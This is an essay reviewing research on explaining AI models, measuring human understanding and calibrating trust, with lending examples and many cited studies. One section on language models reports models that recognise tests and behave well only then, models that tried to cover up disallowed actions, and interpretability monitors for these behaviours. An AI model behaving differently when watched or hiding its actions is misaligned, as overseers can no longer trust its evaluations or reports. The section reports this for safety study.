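To test whether an explanation has taught someone how a model behaves, researchers can show that person new inputs and ask what the model will output. The correct answer is whatever the model outputs, even when the model is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), for example, ran this test with models that priced apartments.

People can score well at predicting a model's output without understanding the model. An experienced loan officer who ignores the explanation and predicts the decision they would make themselves will often match a reasonably accurate model. A fair test therefore needs a comparison group that sees no explanations, and enough cases where the model does something a sensible person would not.

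A more demanding test is to ask someone what the model would output if one input changed. The officer who expected a score of 0.45 and got 0.53 would fail it, despite having correctly read an accurate SHAP explanation. This test is closer to what applicants want to know, and to what officers need to know when deciding whether to ask for another document.

Asking people to spot a model's errors tests whether they know where it fails. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish posts in a Christian newsgroup from posts in an atheist one. It classified 94% of unseen posts correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were from the atheist group.

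Ribeiro and colleagues then made a second version by removing many of these words from the training data. It did worse on the newsgroup posts, at 88.6%, but better on ordinary web pages about religion, at 69.0% against 57.3% for the original. Anyone choosing by accuracy on the newsgroup posts would therefore have picked the version that did worse on web pages. The researchers showed crowd workers explanations from both versions and asked which would do better in the real world. The workers had basic knowledge of religion but no particular expertise in machine learning, and they were good at picking the better version.

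In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. All the training pictures of wolves had snow in the background and none of the husky pictures did, so the classifier learned to detect snow. The researchers showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. At first, ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw explanations that highlighted the snow, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

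So even people with some machine-learning knowledge missed a simple flaw until they saw an explanation. However, the study had no separate group that looked at the pictures a second time without explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the question again. Feature attribution is also good at exposing this kind of flaw, because snow is obviously the wrong feature to use. It would be much harder to catch a lending model that is unreliable for people with short credit histories this way, because credit history is a sensible feature to use and seeing it on the list would not worry anyone.

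### Why self-ratings mislead

The easiest test is to ask people how well they understand the model, but it is also the least reliable, because people tend to overestimate how well they understand how things work. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) called this the illusion of explanatory depth. In their study, people rated their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and rated it lower after writing out step by step how each one worked.

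People rarely have to produce such explanations, so they rarely find out that they can't. They know what a zip is for and can see its parts, and they can easily mistake this for knowing how the parts work together. A feature attribution may have a similar effect on a loan officer. Familiar inputs, and numbers that add up exactly, can make the three-input explanation seem complete.

Chromik and colleagues (2021) tested whether people overestimate how well they understand a model after seeing explanations of it. They gave SHAP explanations to people without a technical background, 40 in a supervised study and 107 online, and found that people rated their understanding lower after being tested on it. Researchers who collect ratings only straight after showing an explanation are therefore likely to overstate how much it taught. Self-ratings are still useful for measuring how confident an operator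 feels, which may well affect what the operator does.

### Large language models

A patient data scientist could trace a single refusal through all 262 numbers in the lending network. Even the people who build large language models can't explain what those models do in comparable detail. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written that the builders don't know in any detail why a model picks one word over another, or why a usually accurate model sometimes makes a mistake.

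Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out how the internal parts of neural networks compute. For several years its most ambitious aim was to reverse-engineer entire models. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's team announced that it had moved away from that aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) states that near-complete reverse-engineering still feels far out of reach. One disappointment was the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few recognisable concepts. The rewritten version leaves out part of the original activity, and the team saw no sign that this error would go away.

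Nanda and colleagues also argue that partial understanding can be enough. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the rate had fallen to zero because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well during them. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with recognising a test. When they subtracted this pattern, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They did this with what Nanda and colleagues call a "highly incomplete understanding" of what was happening inside the model.

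Nanda and colleagues recommend testing such understanding much as one would test a loan officer's, by making a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. If one pattern of activity controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, then removing it should stop the refusals. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the older goal, arguing that mechanistic understanding makes it much easier to find out what is actually happening, and that researchers are finding simpler and more faithful accounts of small parts of networks.

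In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to concentrate on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. Over the past year, it has also moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and other work is pressing. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators need to know what led to this. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so the reasoning people can read may reveal less.

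Lindsey reports more success with translating a model's internal activity into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one way to do this with two copies of the model. One copy turns a snapshot of internal activity into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this.

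The descriptions are easy to read, but this does not prove that they are faithful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the training explicitly rewards faithfulness, so they checked their findings with other methods, such as varying the prompt. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now monitors models in use with systems based on tools of this kind, but the tools are not reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

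This limits what machine-learning knowledge can give an operator. Anthropic's researchers know a great deal about machine learning and have full access to the model, but they still work with partial explanations that may be wrong. An operator who took several courses in machine learning would not gain a mechanistic understanding of a large language model, because nobody has that understanding to teach. The researchers do have the advantage of being able to check an explanation against a second method or rerun the model with a changed input. An operator could do some of this too, if the interface allowed it.

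Some researchers think the internal parts of these models are easier to understand than most of the field believes. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the open language model Qwen3-32B have one main function when each neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two figures come from different models and methods, and Cammarata calls the new view a working hypothesis.

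Knowing what each neuron does wouldn't explain how neurons work together, but it might still be useful. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected individual neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which don't require knowing what any neuron does.

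## What calibrated trust is, and how it is measured

An operator who only partly understands a model still has to decide how much to rely on it. Lee and See reviewed research on similar decisions by people who worked with autopilots, ships and factory controls.

### Misuse, disuse and calibration

Too much trust can lead to misuse, which means relying on automation in a situation it can't handle. Lee and See give the example of pilots who trusted an Airbus A320's autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the plane. Too little trust can lead to disuse, which means rejecting automation that would have helped, as some paper-mill operators did.

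Besides calibration, the overall match between trust and capability, Lee and See describe two other properties of trust. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. An officer has poor resolution if they would trust a network that is right 60% of the time almost as much as one that is right 95% of the time. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. An officer with high specificity trusts the network more on some kinds of applicant than on others, and might trust it less once a recession has made its training data outdated.

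A person can be well calibrated on average and still have no specificity. The lending network is right for roughly 72% of applicants. Suppose it is right for 85% of those with long credit histories and 55% of those with short ones (both figures are invented). An officer who expects it to be right 72% of the time for everyone has the correct average but trusts it too much on short histories and too little on long ones, so the officer's trust is miscalibrated for every applicant.

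Lee and See say trust can have three bases. Performance is what the system does and how reliably it has done it. Process is how the system works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is what its designers built it for. Knowing a system's performance and purpose is functional understanding, while knowing its process is closer to mechanistic understanding. A feature attribution gives an officer a little information about process and none about performance, so it could easily raise trust without calibrating it. Lee and See report that trust with several bases can be quite stable, while trust with only one can be volatile.

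### Why a questionnaire is not enough

The obvious way to measure trust is to ask people. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) had participants rate four statements on a seven-point scale, including "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy."

Suppose the loan officers at two banks both rate their trust in their bank's network at 5 out of 7 on average, but one network judges 90% of applicants correctly and the other 60%. At most one group's trust can be well calibrated, and we can't tell which from the scores. Knowing each network's accuracy would not completely settle it either, because nobody has established what percentage a 5 stands for.

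Some researchers partly avoid this problem by varying the system's reliability. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) describes an experiment in which people rated their trust in a robot whose reliability was sometimes high and sometimes low. If the ratings rise and fall with reliability, trust responds to it, but the ratings could still be too high or too low throughout.

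People also don't always act on the trust they report. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they would rely on the AI followed its advice more often, but their answers explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. Lee and See cite an experiment that used a scale of complacency about automation, which is supposed to identify people who trust it too readily. In one condition, high scorers caught more of the automation's failures than low scorers did (53.4% versus 18.7%).

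### Comparing ratings with accuracy

If people give their trust as a percentage, researchers can compare it directly with the system's accuracy:

gap = |*T* − *A*|

Here *T* is a person's average rating and *A* is the share of cases in which the system was right, both between 0 and 1. If a person's average rating is 0.70 and the system is right in 12 of 15 cases (0.80), the gap is 0.10.

A person's gap can be small or large depending on which measure of accuracy the researchers choose. They could use the system's accuracy on thousands of test cases, or on only the cases this person saw. For a system that looks for cancer, they might prefer recall, the share of cancers it catches, because missing a cancer is worse than a false alarm.

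The gap also does not measure specificity. It would be zero for the officer who expects the network to be right 72% of the time about everyone. It would also be zero for an officer who rated the wrong predictions high and the right ones low, as long as the ratings averaged 0.72.

### Counting the wrong answers that people accept

Another approach is to look at the answers a person accepts and count how many are wrong. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, call this share false trust:

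false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

False trust is useful to measure because it is how often a person who acts on the AI's answers will go wrong, but it depends on the AI's accuracy as well as on the person. Suppose someone accepts 80% of an AI's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. If half of the AI's answers are wrong, a third of the accepted answers will be wrong. If only one answer in ten is wrong, the figure falls to about 5%, although the person is no better at spotting mistakes. Researchers can therefore compare false trust between two groups only if the AI was equally accurate for both.

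A person can also lower this figure by accepting very few answers. Someone who accepts only one answer, which happens to be right, has no false trust but has rejected every other right answer. Palod and colleagues therefore also report how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones.

### Switching and holding firm

A person who accepts an AI's answer may not be relying on it, because they may already have had the same answer in mind. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) therefore uses the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) classes the switch fraction as a measure of how much people rely on AI, and treats measuring whether they rely on it *appropriately* as a harder problem.

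Schemmer and colleagues separate good switches from bad ones. A participant first answers alone, then sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer. They leave out the cases in which the participant and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whose judgement the participant relied on. For the rest, they calculate two rates:

relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice ÷ cases where the person was wrong and the AI right

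relative self-reliance = correct answers kept ÷ cases where the person was right and the AI wrong

Suppose a loan officer and the network initially disagree about 40 applicants, with these results (again invented):

| | Officer switches | Officer holds firm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer wrong, network right | 21 | 9 | 30 |
| Officer right, network wrong | 6 | 4 | 10 |

Relative AI reliance is 21/30, or 0.70, and relative self-reliance is 4/10, or 0.40. The officer followed most of the good advice but also most of the bad. The switch fraction, 27/40, does not show this because it counts both kinds of switch together.

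The two rates are easiest to interpret together, because they add up to about 1 for someone who can't tell good advice from bad. For example, an officer who switched at random 70% of the time would average 0.70 on the first rate and 0.30 on the second. The officer in the table switched for 70% of the good advice and 60% of the bad, which gives rates of 0.70 and 0.40. Their sum, 1.10, is only slight evidence that the officer can tell good advice from bad.

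The table also shows whether the officer and the network do better together than alone. On these 40 applicants, the officer alone would have been right 10 times and the network alone 30 times. Together they were right 25 times. The network helped the officer, but the bank would have done better to follow the network every time. When the officer rejected the network's advice, the officer was right four times and wrong nine times. Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only when the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

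Nobody should expect both rates to reach 1. Schemmer and colleagues point out that some errors are random, with no pattern that a person could notice. If all the network's errors were like this, the best policy would be to follow either the person or the network, whichever was more accurate on average. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) offers a fairer standard, the best result anyone could get by combining the information in the person's own prediction and the AI's.

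Researchers have not agreed on one of these measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) identifies three main views of appropriate reliance and finds little research on whether they are valid across fields. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* adds that researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, although the two concepts differ. A paper that reports improved "calibration" may therefore have counted only how often people followed advice.

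### What earlier experiments found about explanations

By 2020, several experiments had found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these experiments was usually much better at the task than the people were. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51% of the time, the AI was right 87% of the time, and people helped by the AI were right 75% of the time. Anything that makes people follow such an AI more often will improve their results, even if it doesn't help them notice its mistakes.

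Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI that was about as accurate as the people. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering questions from a law-school admission test. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, this was usually a set of words highlighted by LIME. For the law-school questions, the researchers wrote short arguments, including arguments for wrong answers.

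The AI's help improved people's results, but adding explanations did not measurably improve them further. On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw highlighted words as an explanation were right 88% of the time.

Although the averages were similar, the explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Explaining the AI's chosen answer raised people's accuracy when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, it lowered their accuracy on beer reviews and law-school questions, but on book reviews people corrected more of the AI's mistakes with this kind of explanation than without it. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews were easy to see, so participants may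 have learned to rely on it less.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried to make people think harder before accepting advice, for example by having them commit to an answer before they saw the AI's. These measures reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, and they most helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. But the study found a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they trusted and liked it.

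Schemmer and colleagues' measure also requires people to answer before seeing the AI's prediction, a step the researchers acknowledge may itself reduce over-reliance. Officers who see the network's prediction straight away may therefore stick with their own judgment less often than an experiment suggests.

Schemmer and colleagues used their two rates to test LIME explanations with 199 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were fake. They picked 16 reviews for each person so that the AI was wrong about half of them. The results were:

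| | No explanation | LIME explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to correct advice | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Resisted wrong advice | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Trust rating (out of 7) | 4.45 | 4.40 |

People who saw explanations took more of the good advice, though the difference was only just statistically significant. They resisted wrong advice about as often as people who didn't see them. The trust questionnaire showed no change, so researchers who used only the questionnaire would have missed the effect.

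The 71.9% probably reflects how seldom people changed their minds, though Schemmer and colleagues read it as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. Without explanations, people switched for 29.6% of the good advice and 28.1% of the bad, as one would expect if they couldn't tell the difference. With explanations, they switched for 38.9% and 30.5%. This suggests some improvement, but their final answers were still right only 56.3% of the time.

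More recent evidence is closer to Bansal and colleagues' result. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But their effect on how often people followed advice was not detectably different for correct and incorrect advice. If most of an AI's advice is right, following it more often is enough to raise the appropriate-reliance score.

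### Telling people about a system's limitations

Another way to calibrate trust is to tell people what a system can and can't do before they use it. Ventura and colleagues tested this in October 2025 with 418 UK adults, who were broadly representative by age, sex and region and not chosen for any expertise. Each person looked at 15 images of skin lesions alongside an AI's assessment, which included a score for how likely the lesion was to be melanoma, a score for how familiar this kind of image was to the model, and a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction.

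Ventura and colleagues randomly gave each participant one of five introductions to the system:

- an explanation of the panel with no examples;
- two examples of confident predictions;
- two examples of unconfident predictions;
- one example of each;
- one example of each, plus a warning that rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction even though the lesion was the same.

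Ventura and colleagues also randomly assigned participants to one of five sets of cases, and the AI's accuracy differed between sets. Participants rated each prediction from 0 to 100 for trust, trustworthiness and likely accuracy, and filled in a general trust questionnaire before and after the task. The researchers then calculated how far these ratings were from six measures of the AI's actual performance.

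Only the warning about limitations made a reliable difference to calibration, and only in ratings of individual cases. Even there, the group that received the warning differed significantly from the group that saw no examples on only three of the six performance measures for trust and four of the six for estimated accuracy. The warned group's trust in individual cases also did not differ significantly from that of the groups that saw examples without a warning, so the warning itself may have contributed little.

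The warning also didn't lower trust. People who received it rated their trust in the individual predictions at about 0.73 on average, compared with 0.67 for those who saw no examples. Perhaps a system whose makers admit its faults seems more trustworthy. Lee and See list openness among the qualities that support trust.

The set of cases seemed to affect calibration much more than the introduction did. It accounted for about 31% of the variation in calibration on individual cases, and the introductions for about another 3%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that participants noticed how good the predictions were, but participants may have noticed less than this implies. Calibration here is the distance between a rating and the AI's performance, and for most of the measures that performance varied from one set to another. Someone who answered 0.70 to everything would look well calibrated on one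 set and badly calibrated on another without noticing any difference in the predictions. The set accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

Ventura and colleagues also expected calibration to improve over the 15 cases, but found no evidence that it did. This was a weak test, because they could not get a reliable statistical model of how calibration changed from case to case. Participants also had little chance to learn, because they never saw the true diagnoses. In Bansal and colleagues' study, participants found out after each answer whether it was right. A loan officer gets some feedback, but it can take two years to learn whether a borrower repaid, and the bank never learns whether a refused applicant would have.

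Participants' ratings of trust, trustworthiness and accuracy were also strongly correlated (0.87 to 0.93), so they may not have seen much difference between the three questions. People who did better on a short test of AI knowledge did not trust the system noticeably more or less. However, the test had only five questions and was not very reliable, so this result is poor evidence that such knowledge has no effect on trust.

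### Do reasoning traces persuade without informing?

Large language models can explain their answers fluently in ordinary language, whether the answers are right or wrong. Before giving a final answer, some also produce a reasoning trace, a long text that looks like step-by-step working. Palod and colleagues tested whether traces and other explanations help people recognise wrong answers.

In the study, high-school graduates judged a model's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. They knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each person saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly.

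There were 25 people in each of five groups. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw the full reasoning trace, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments on both sides. The table shows how often each group accepted right and wrong answers, and the difference between the two:

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference (points) |
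|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Argument that it is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", because they make people accept more answers, right or wrong. They say only arguments on both sides improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

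The paper's figures don't support this conclusion about traces. An explanation that persuaded people without informing them would raise acceptance of right and wrong answers by similar amounts. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong answers. (Another table in the paper gives slightly different figures, which imply that acceptance of wrong answers rose from about 53% to 55%, and of right answers from 61% to 76%.) People who saw the trace judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same as people who saw both sides.

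The summary also did better than no explanation on both right and wrong answers. False trust was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw no explanation. The one-sided argument fits the claim best because people accepted wrong answers most often with it, but it raised acceptance of right answers by more.

Participants' opinions of the traces provide somewhat better evidence of persuasion. When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time but judged only 55.8% of answers correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. So a trace that people liked was a poor guide to whether the answer was right. However, people who had already accepted an answer may have been more inclined to call its trace helpful. The unhelpful traces also seem to have carried some information, because most of their answers were wrong.

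All of these comparisons are uncertain. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a difference of less than about 14 points between two groups could plausibly be due to chance. The threshold is higher still because each person made several judgements. On wrong answers, two-sided arguments did about 7 points better than showing nothing, which is well below the threshold. The trace's effect on right answers is close to it. The experiment therefore gives no good reason to think that traces make people accept more wrong answers, but it is too small to rule this out.

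What participants already knew may have mattered too. On problems they said they couldn't solve, they judged 46.7% of answers correctly with no explanation and 58.9% with the trace, the best result of the five groups. On problems they said they could answer immediately, people who saw no explanation did best, at 80.0%. Splitting the results this way leaves even fewer judgements in each group.

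## Whether understanding a model leads to calibrated trust

Experiments such as Palod and colleagues' measure which answers people accept, but not how well they understand the model that produced them. If an explanation fails to calibrate trust, people may have learned nothing about the model, or learned something that doesn't help them judge its advice. Only studies that measure both understanding and trust can distinguish these possibilities. Some researchers doubt that understanding and trust are closely related.

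### Understanding without trust, and trust without understanding

Hall, Gill and Schmidt (2019), in *Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning*, argue that people can understand a model without trusting it and trust a model without understanding it. Their first example is a model that predicts whether credit-card customers will default. Shapley values showed that it relied heavily on the status of the customer's most recent payment. They then found that the model often failed to predict default by customers who had recently paid on time, and often wrongly predicted it for customers who had recently paid late. They concluded that the model was explainable but probably not trustworthy.

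Their second example is fraud detection. Financial companies used neural networks to spot fraud years before reliable explanation methods were widely available, and trusted the networks that performed well.

The first of these cases suggests that understanding a model can help calibrate trust, because the people who knew what the model was doing trusted it less and were right to. But the Shapley values alone would not have been enough, because a lender would expect a credit model to give weight to recent payments. A comparison with what customers actually did was needed to show that this model gave them too much. Hall and colleagues accordingly recommend using explanations to increase understanding, and debugging and tests for discrimination to promote trust.

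### Testing a model without opening it

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, makes the stronger claim that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, while black-box interaction is both. Black-box interaction means running a model on any inputs one chooses without seeing how it works.

Shen starts from the idea that people trust a model to do something in particular, which he calls a contract. A contract specifies the tasks, the kind of data and what counts as success. For example, a bank might want its lending network to be right about at least 80% of applicants with short credit histories. Deciding whether to trust the network then means estimating

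P(the model fulfils the contract | evidence about its behaviour)

Shen calls a piece of evidence, together with the conclusion it supports, a behaviour certificate. How much evidence people can collect depends on their access to the model:

| Level | Access | Lending example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does not know the model exists | An applicant who thinks a person made the decision |
| 1 | Knows about the model but can run it only in limited ways | An officer who sees one prediction per applicant |
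| 2 | Can run the model at will | A tester who tries thousands of invented applicants |
| 3 | Can run it at will and see how it works | A data scientist with the two-rule model |

The argument is that trust concerns what a model will do, and anyone with level 2 access can find that out by running the model on any task and any data. Level 3 only adds the ability to see inside the model, so interpretability is not necessary for calibrated trust. It is not sufficient either, because reading a complicated program is a poor way to learn how it will behave, which is why software engineers test their programs even when they can read every line.

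This fits many ordinary cases. Doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. Shen mentions heart patients who check their pulse by hand after getting a pacemaker but gradually stop as they learn to trust it.

However, running a model shows only what it predicts, and a tester also needs to know the right answers. A bank could run its network on every applicant it has refused and still not know which of them would have repaid. Shen acknowledges that black-box testing requires a clearly defined contract and enough data. This is a large concession, because lenders often lack both when they are unsure whether to trust a model.

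The claim that black-box interaction is necessary is also weaker in the body of the paper than in its title. Shen argues that it is necessary "on many real problems", but accepts that knowing the internals can be enough when both the model and the contract are simple. Someone can check that the two-rule credit model ignores recent credit inquiries by reading its rules.

Shen argues only against the need for mechanistic understanding. People who have good behaviour certificates for a model know what it does and where it fails. This is functional understanding, and Shen thinks trust depends on it. Most operators could not collect this evidence themselves, since they have level 1 access at best. Shen wants developers to prepare the certificates and explain them in plain language, so a loan officer would also have to trust the developers.

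### How understanding can improve trust

Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, give an example in which understanding makes a poor model useful. Suppose a lending model is right about half of all applicants, no better than a coin toss. An explanation then reveals that it is right about 80% of those with long credit histories and 20% of those with short ones (the figures are invented and assume equal numbers of each). The loan officer now knows when to trust the model. By following it for long histories and doing the opposite for short ones, the officer will be right 80% of the time, even though the model is no more accurate than before.

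The officer has gained functional understanding, which in this case is hard to separate from calibrated trust, because someone who knows where a model fails also knows when not to rely on it. The bank could also have found this pattern without looking inside the model, by comparing its predictions with repayment records. The example therefore supports explanations that show where a model fails, but it is little evidence for those that only list the inputs the model used.

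Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it, and they distinguish two sources of such trust. Intrinsic trust comes from seeing that a model reasons as one thinks it should. Extrinsic trust comes from the model's behaviour, such as its results on a test or an expert's opinion of it. They compare intrinsic trust to trusting a doctor who cites respectable studies, and extrinsic trust to trusting a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. The two can fail in different circumstances, and Jacovi and colleagues don't say that either is better.

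### When conditions change

According to Jacovi and colleagues, a model's track record is a good guide to its future performance only if the data are accurate and representative, the world does not change much, and the measure of success matches what the person wants from the model. Shen describes developers of early medical models who tested them on one hospital's data and wrongly concluded that they would work at another.

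Using a model can change the conditions that made its predictions accurate, as the pneumonia model from the 1990s shows. Its rule that asthmatics were at low risk matched the hospital records because those patients had gone straight to intensive care. A hospital that believed the model and sent them home would have taken away the care that made the prediction correct. More testing on the old records would only have confirmed the rule, but a doctor who read it could see the problem.

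Shen could point out that a tester would have found the same thing by entering two patients who differed only in whether they had asthma, but the tester would have had to think of trying asthma. Shen himself counts it as an advantage of interpretability that it can reveal a model's failures with little or no data. He mentions an image classifier that used spoons to recognise chocolate sauce. People who know this can expect the classifier to fail on pictures of sauce without a spoon before they have collected any.

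Evidence that a model reasons well is less conclusive than evidence that it reasons badly. Suppose a lending model refuses people with large card balances because such people often defaulted in its training data. Then a recession begins, and many people with small balances lose their jobs and default too. The model's explanations would look as sensible as before, so the bank would discover the problem only from the new defaults. Examining a model's reasoning is therefore most useful for finding cases where it has been right for a bad reason, and an up-to-date track record is more useful for noticing when a good reason stops working.

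Intrinsic trust also requires that the explanation be faithful and that the person have some idea of what good reasoning would look like. Jacovi and colleagues point out that a layperson may be able to follow a small decision tree for an expert task and still be unable to tell whether it makes sense.

### Why people with the same understanding may trust differently

Páez argues in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that there is "no simple correlation between explanation and trust". Trusting a model involves deciding to accept its output and act on it. That decision depends partly on what people know about the model, but also on their goals, resources and willingness to take risks.

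A simple calculation illustrates this. Suppose a lender gains *g* if a borrower repays and loses *l* if the borrower defaults, and *p* is the probability of repayment. On average, lending is profitable if

*p* × *g* > (1 − *p*) × *l*, or equivalently *p* > *l*/(*g* + *l*)

Suppose two lenders use the same model, and both correctly believe that when it predicts "good" for a certain kind of applicant, it is right 80% of the time. Each would earn $2,000 from a repaid loan. The first would lose $10,000 on a default, so it lends only if the probability of repayment is above 83%, and it rejects the applicant. The second holds collateral and would lose only $4,000, so its threshold is 67%, and it makes the loan. Both understand the model and judge its accuracy equally well, but only the second is willing to depend on it. A researcher who counted how often each lender followed the model might wrongly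 conclude that the first trusted it too little.

The calculation leaves out a lot, and Páez leaves open whether decision theory can adequately explain trust in AI. But the calculation does show why researchers need to measure people's beliefs about a model's accuracy separately from their decisions to use it.

Páez also argues that an explanation need not be literally true to produce understanding. Scientists learn from idealised models that they know are false in places, and people might learn about an opaque model from a simpler approximation. This is hard to reconcile with Jacovi and colleagues' view that intrinsic trust requires understanding the model's true reasoning. An approximation that matches the lending network for typical applicants could help an officer a lot on most days, but it might be wrong about the unusual applicants for whom the officer most needs to know whether to trust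 the network.

### People who could predict a model but not correct it

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018; published 2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether seeing how a model works helps people predict it, follow it when it is right and notice when it is wrong. Across four experiments, 3,800 crowd workers estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help.

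The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups. Four groups saw a model that computed a weighted sum of either two facts about each apartment (size and number of bathrooms) or eight, with the weights either shown or hidden. The predictions were the same in all four versions, so any difference in behaviour between these groups had to come from the presentation. The fifth group had no model.

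Participants first practised on ten apartments and learned what each had sold for. They then saw 12 more. For each one they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. If *m* is the model's prediction, the researchers measured

simulation error = |*m* − the participant's guess at *m*|

deviation = |*m* − the participant's own estimate of the price|

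A low simulation error means that someone can predict the model's output, and a low deviation means that they follow it. Following the model is good when it is right and bad when it is wrong.

The last two apartments tested whether participants would catch the model's mistakes. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Participants who saw the weights had this figure on the screen.

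People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were the best at predicting its output. But on the ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact model as a black box, even though following it more closely would have helped, because it was more accurate than the participants. On the apartment with three bathrooms, where the model's price was much too high, people who could see the weights stayed closer to that price than people who couldn't. So transparency improved understanding, measured by how well people could predict the model, but did not lead them to rely on it more appropriately.

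The results were much the same in a second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US average. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights gave people too much to look at, so they overlooked the strange layout. Two further experiments supported this. When participants estimated all the prices before they heard about the model, those who later saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. And when participants saw an on-screen notice that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared.

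A warning that the apartment was odd therefore helped participants, and such a warning requires no knowledge of how the model works. Participants already had enough information to work out that the model would make a mistake, but they didn't connect it with the apartment in front of them. Similarly, a loan officer who has studied a list of the network's weights might miss a strange application that a colleague without the list would notice.

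These results may not generalise far. The finding about mistakes comes from very few apartments, all unusual, one of which the researchers made up. The researchers also paid participants in the first two experiments a flat $2.50, however well they did. Jacovi and colleagues hold that trust exists only where a person has something to lose. By that standard, these experiments measured reliance on a model but hardly tested trust.

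### Explanations on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, compared four kinds of explanation on two tasks. In one, 782 participants predicted whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 participants predicted whether the main kind of tree in an area was spruce or fir. They chose these tasks because people would know more about one than the other, and in a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about the reoffending task.

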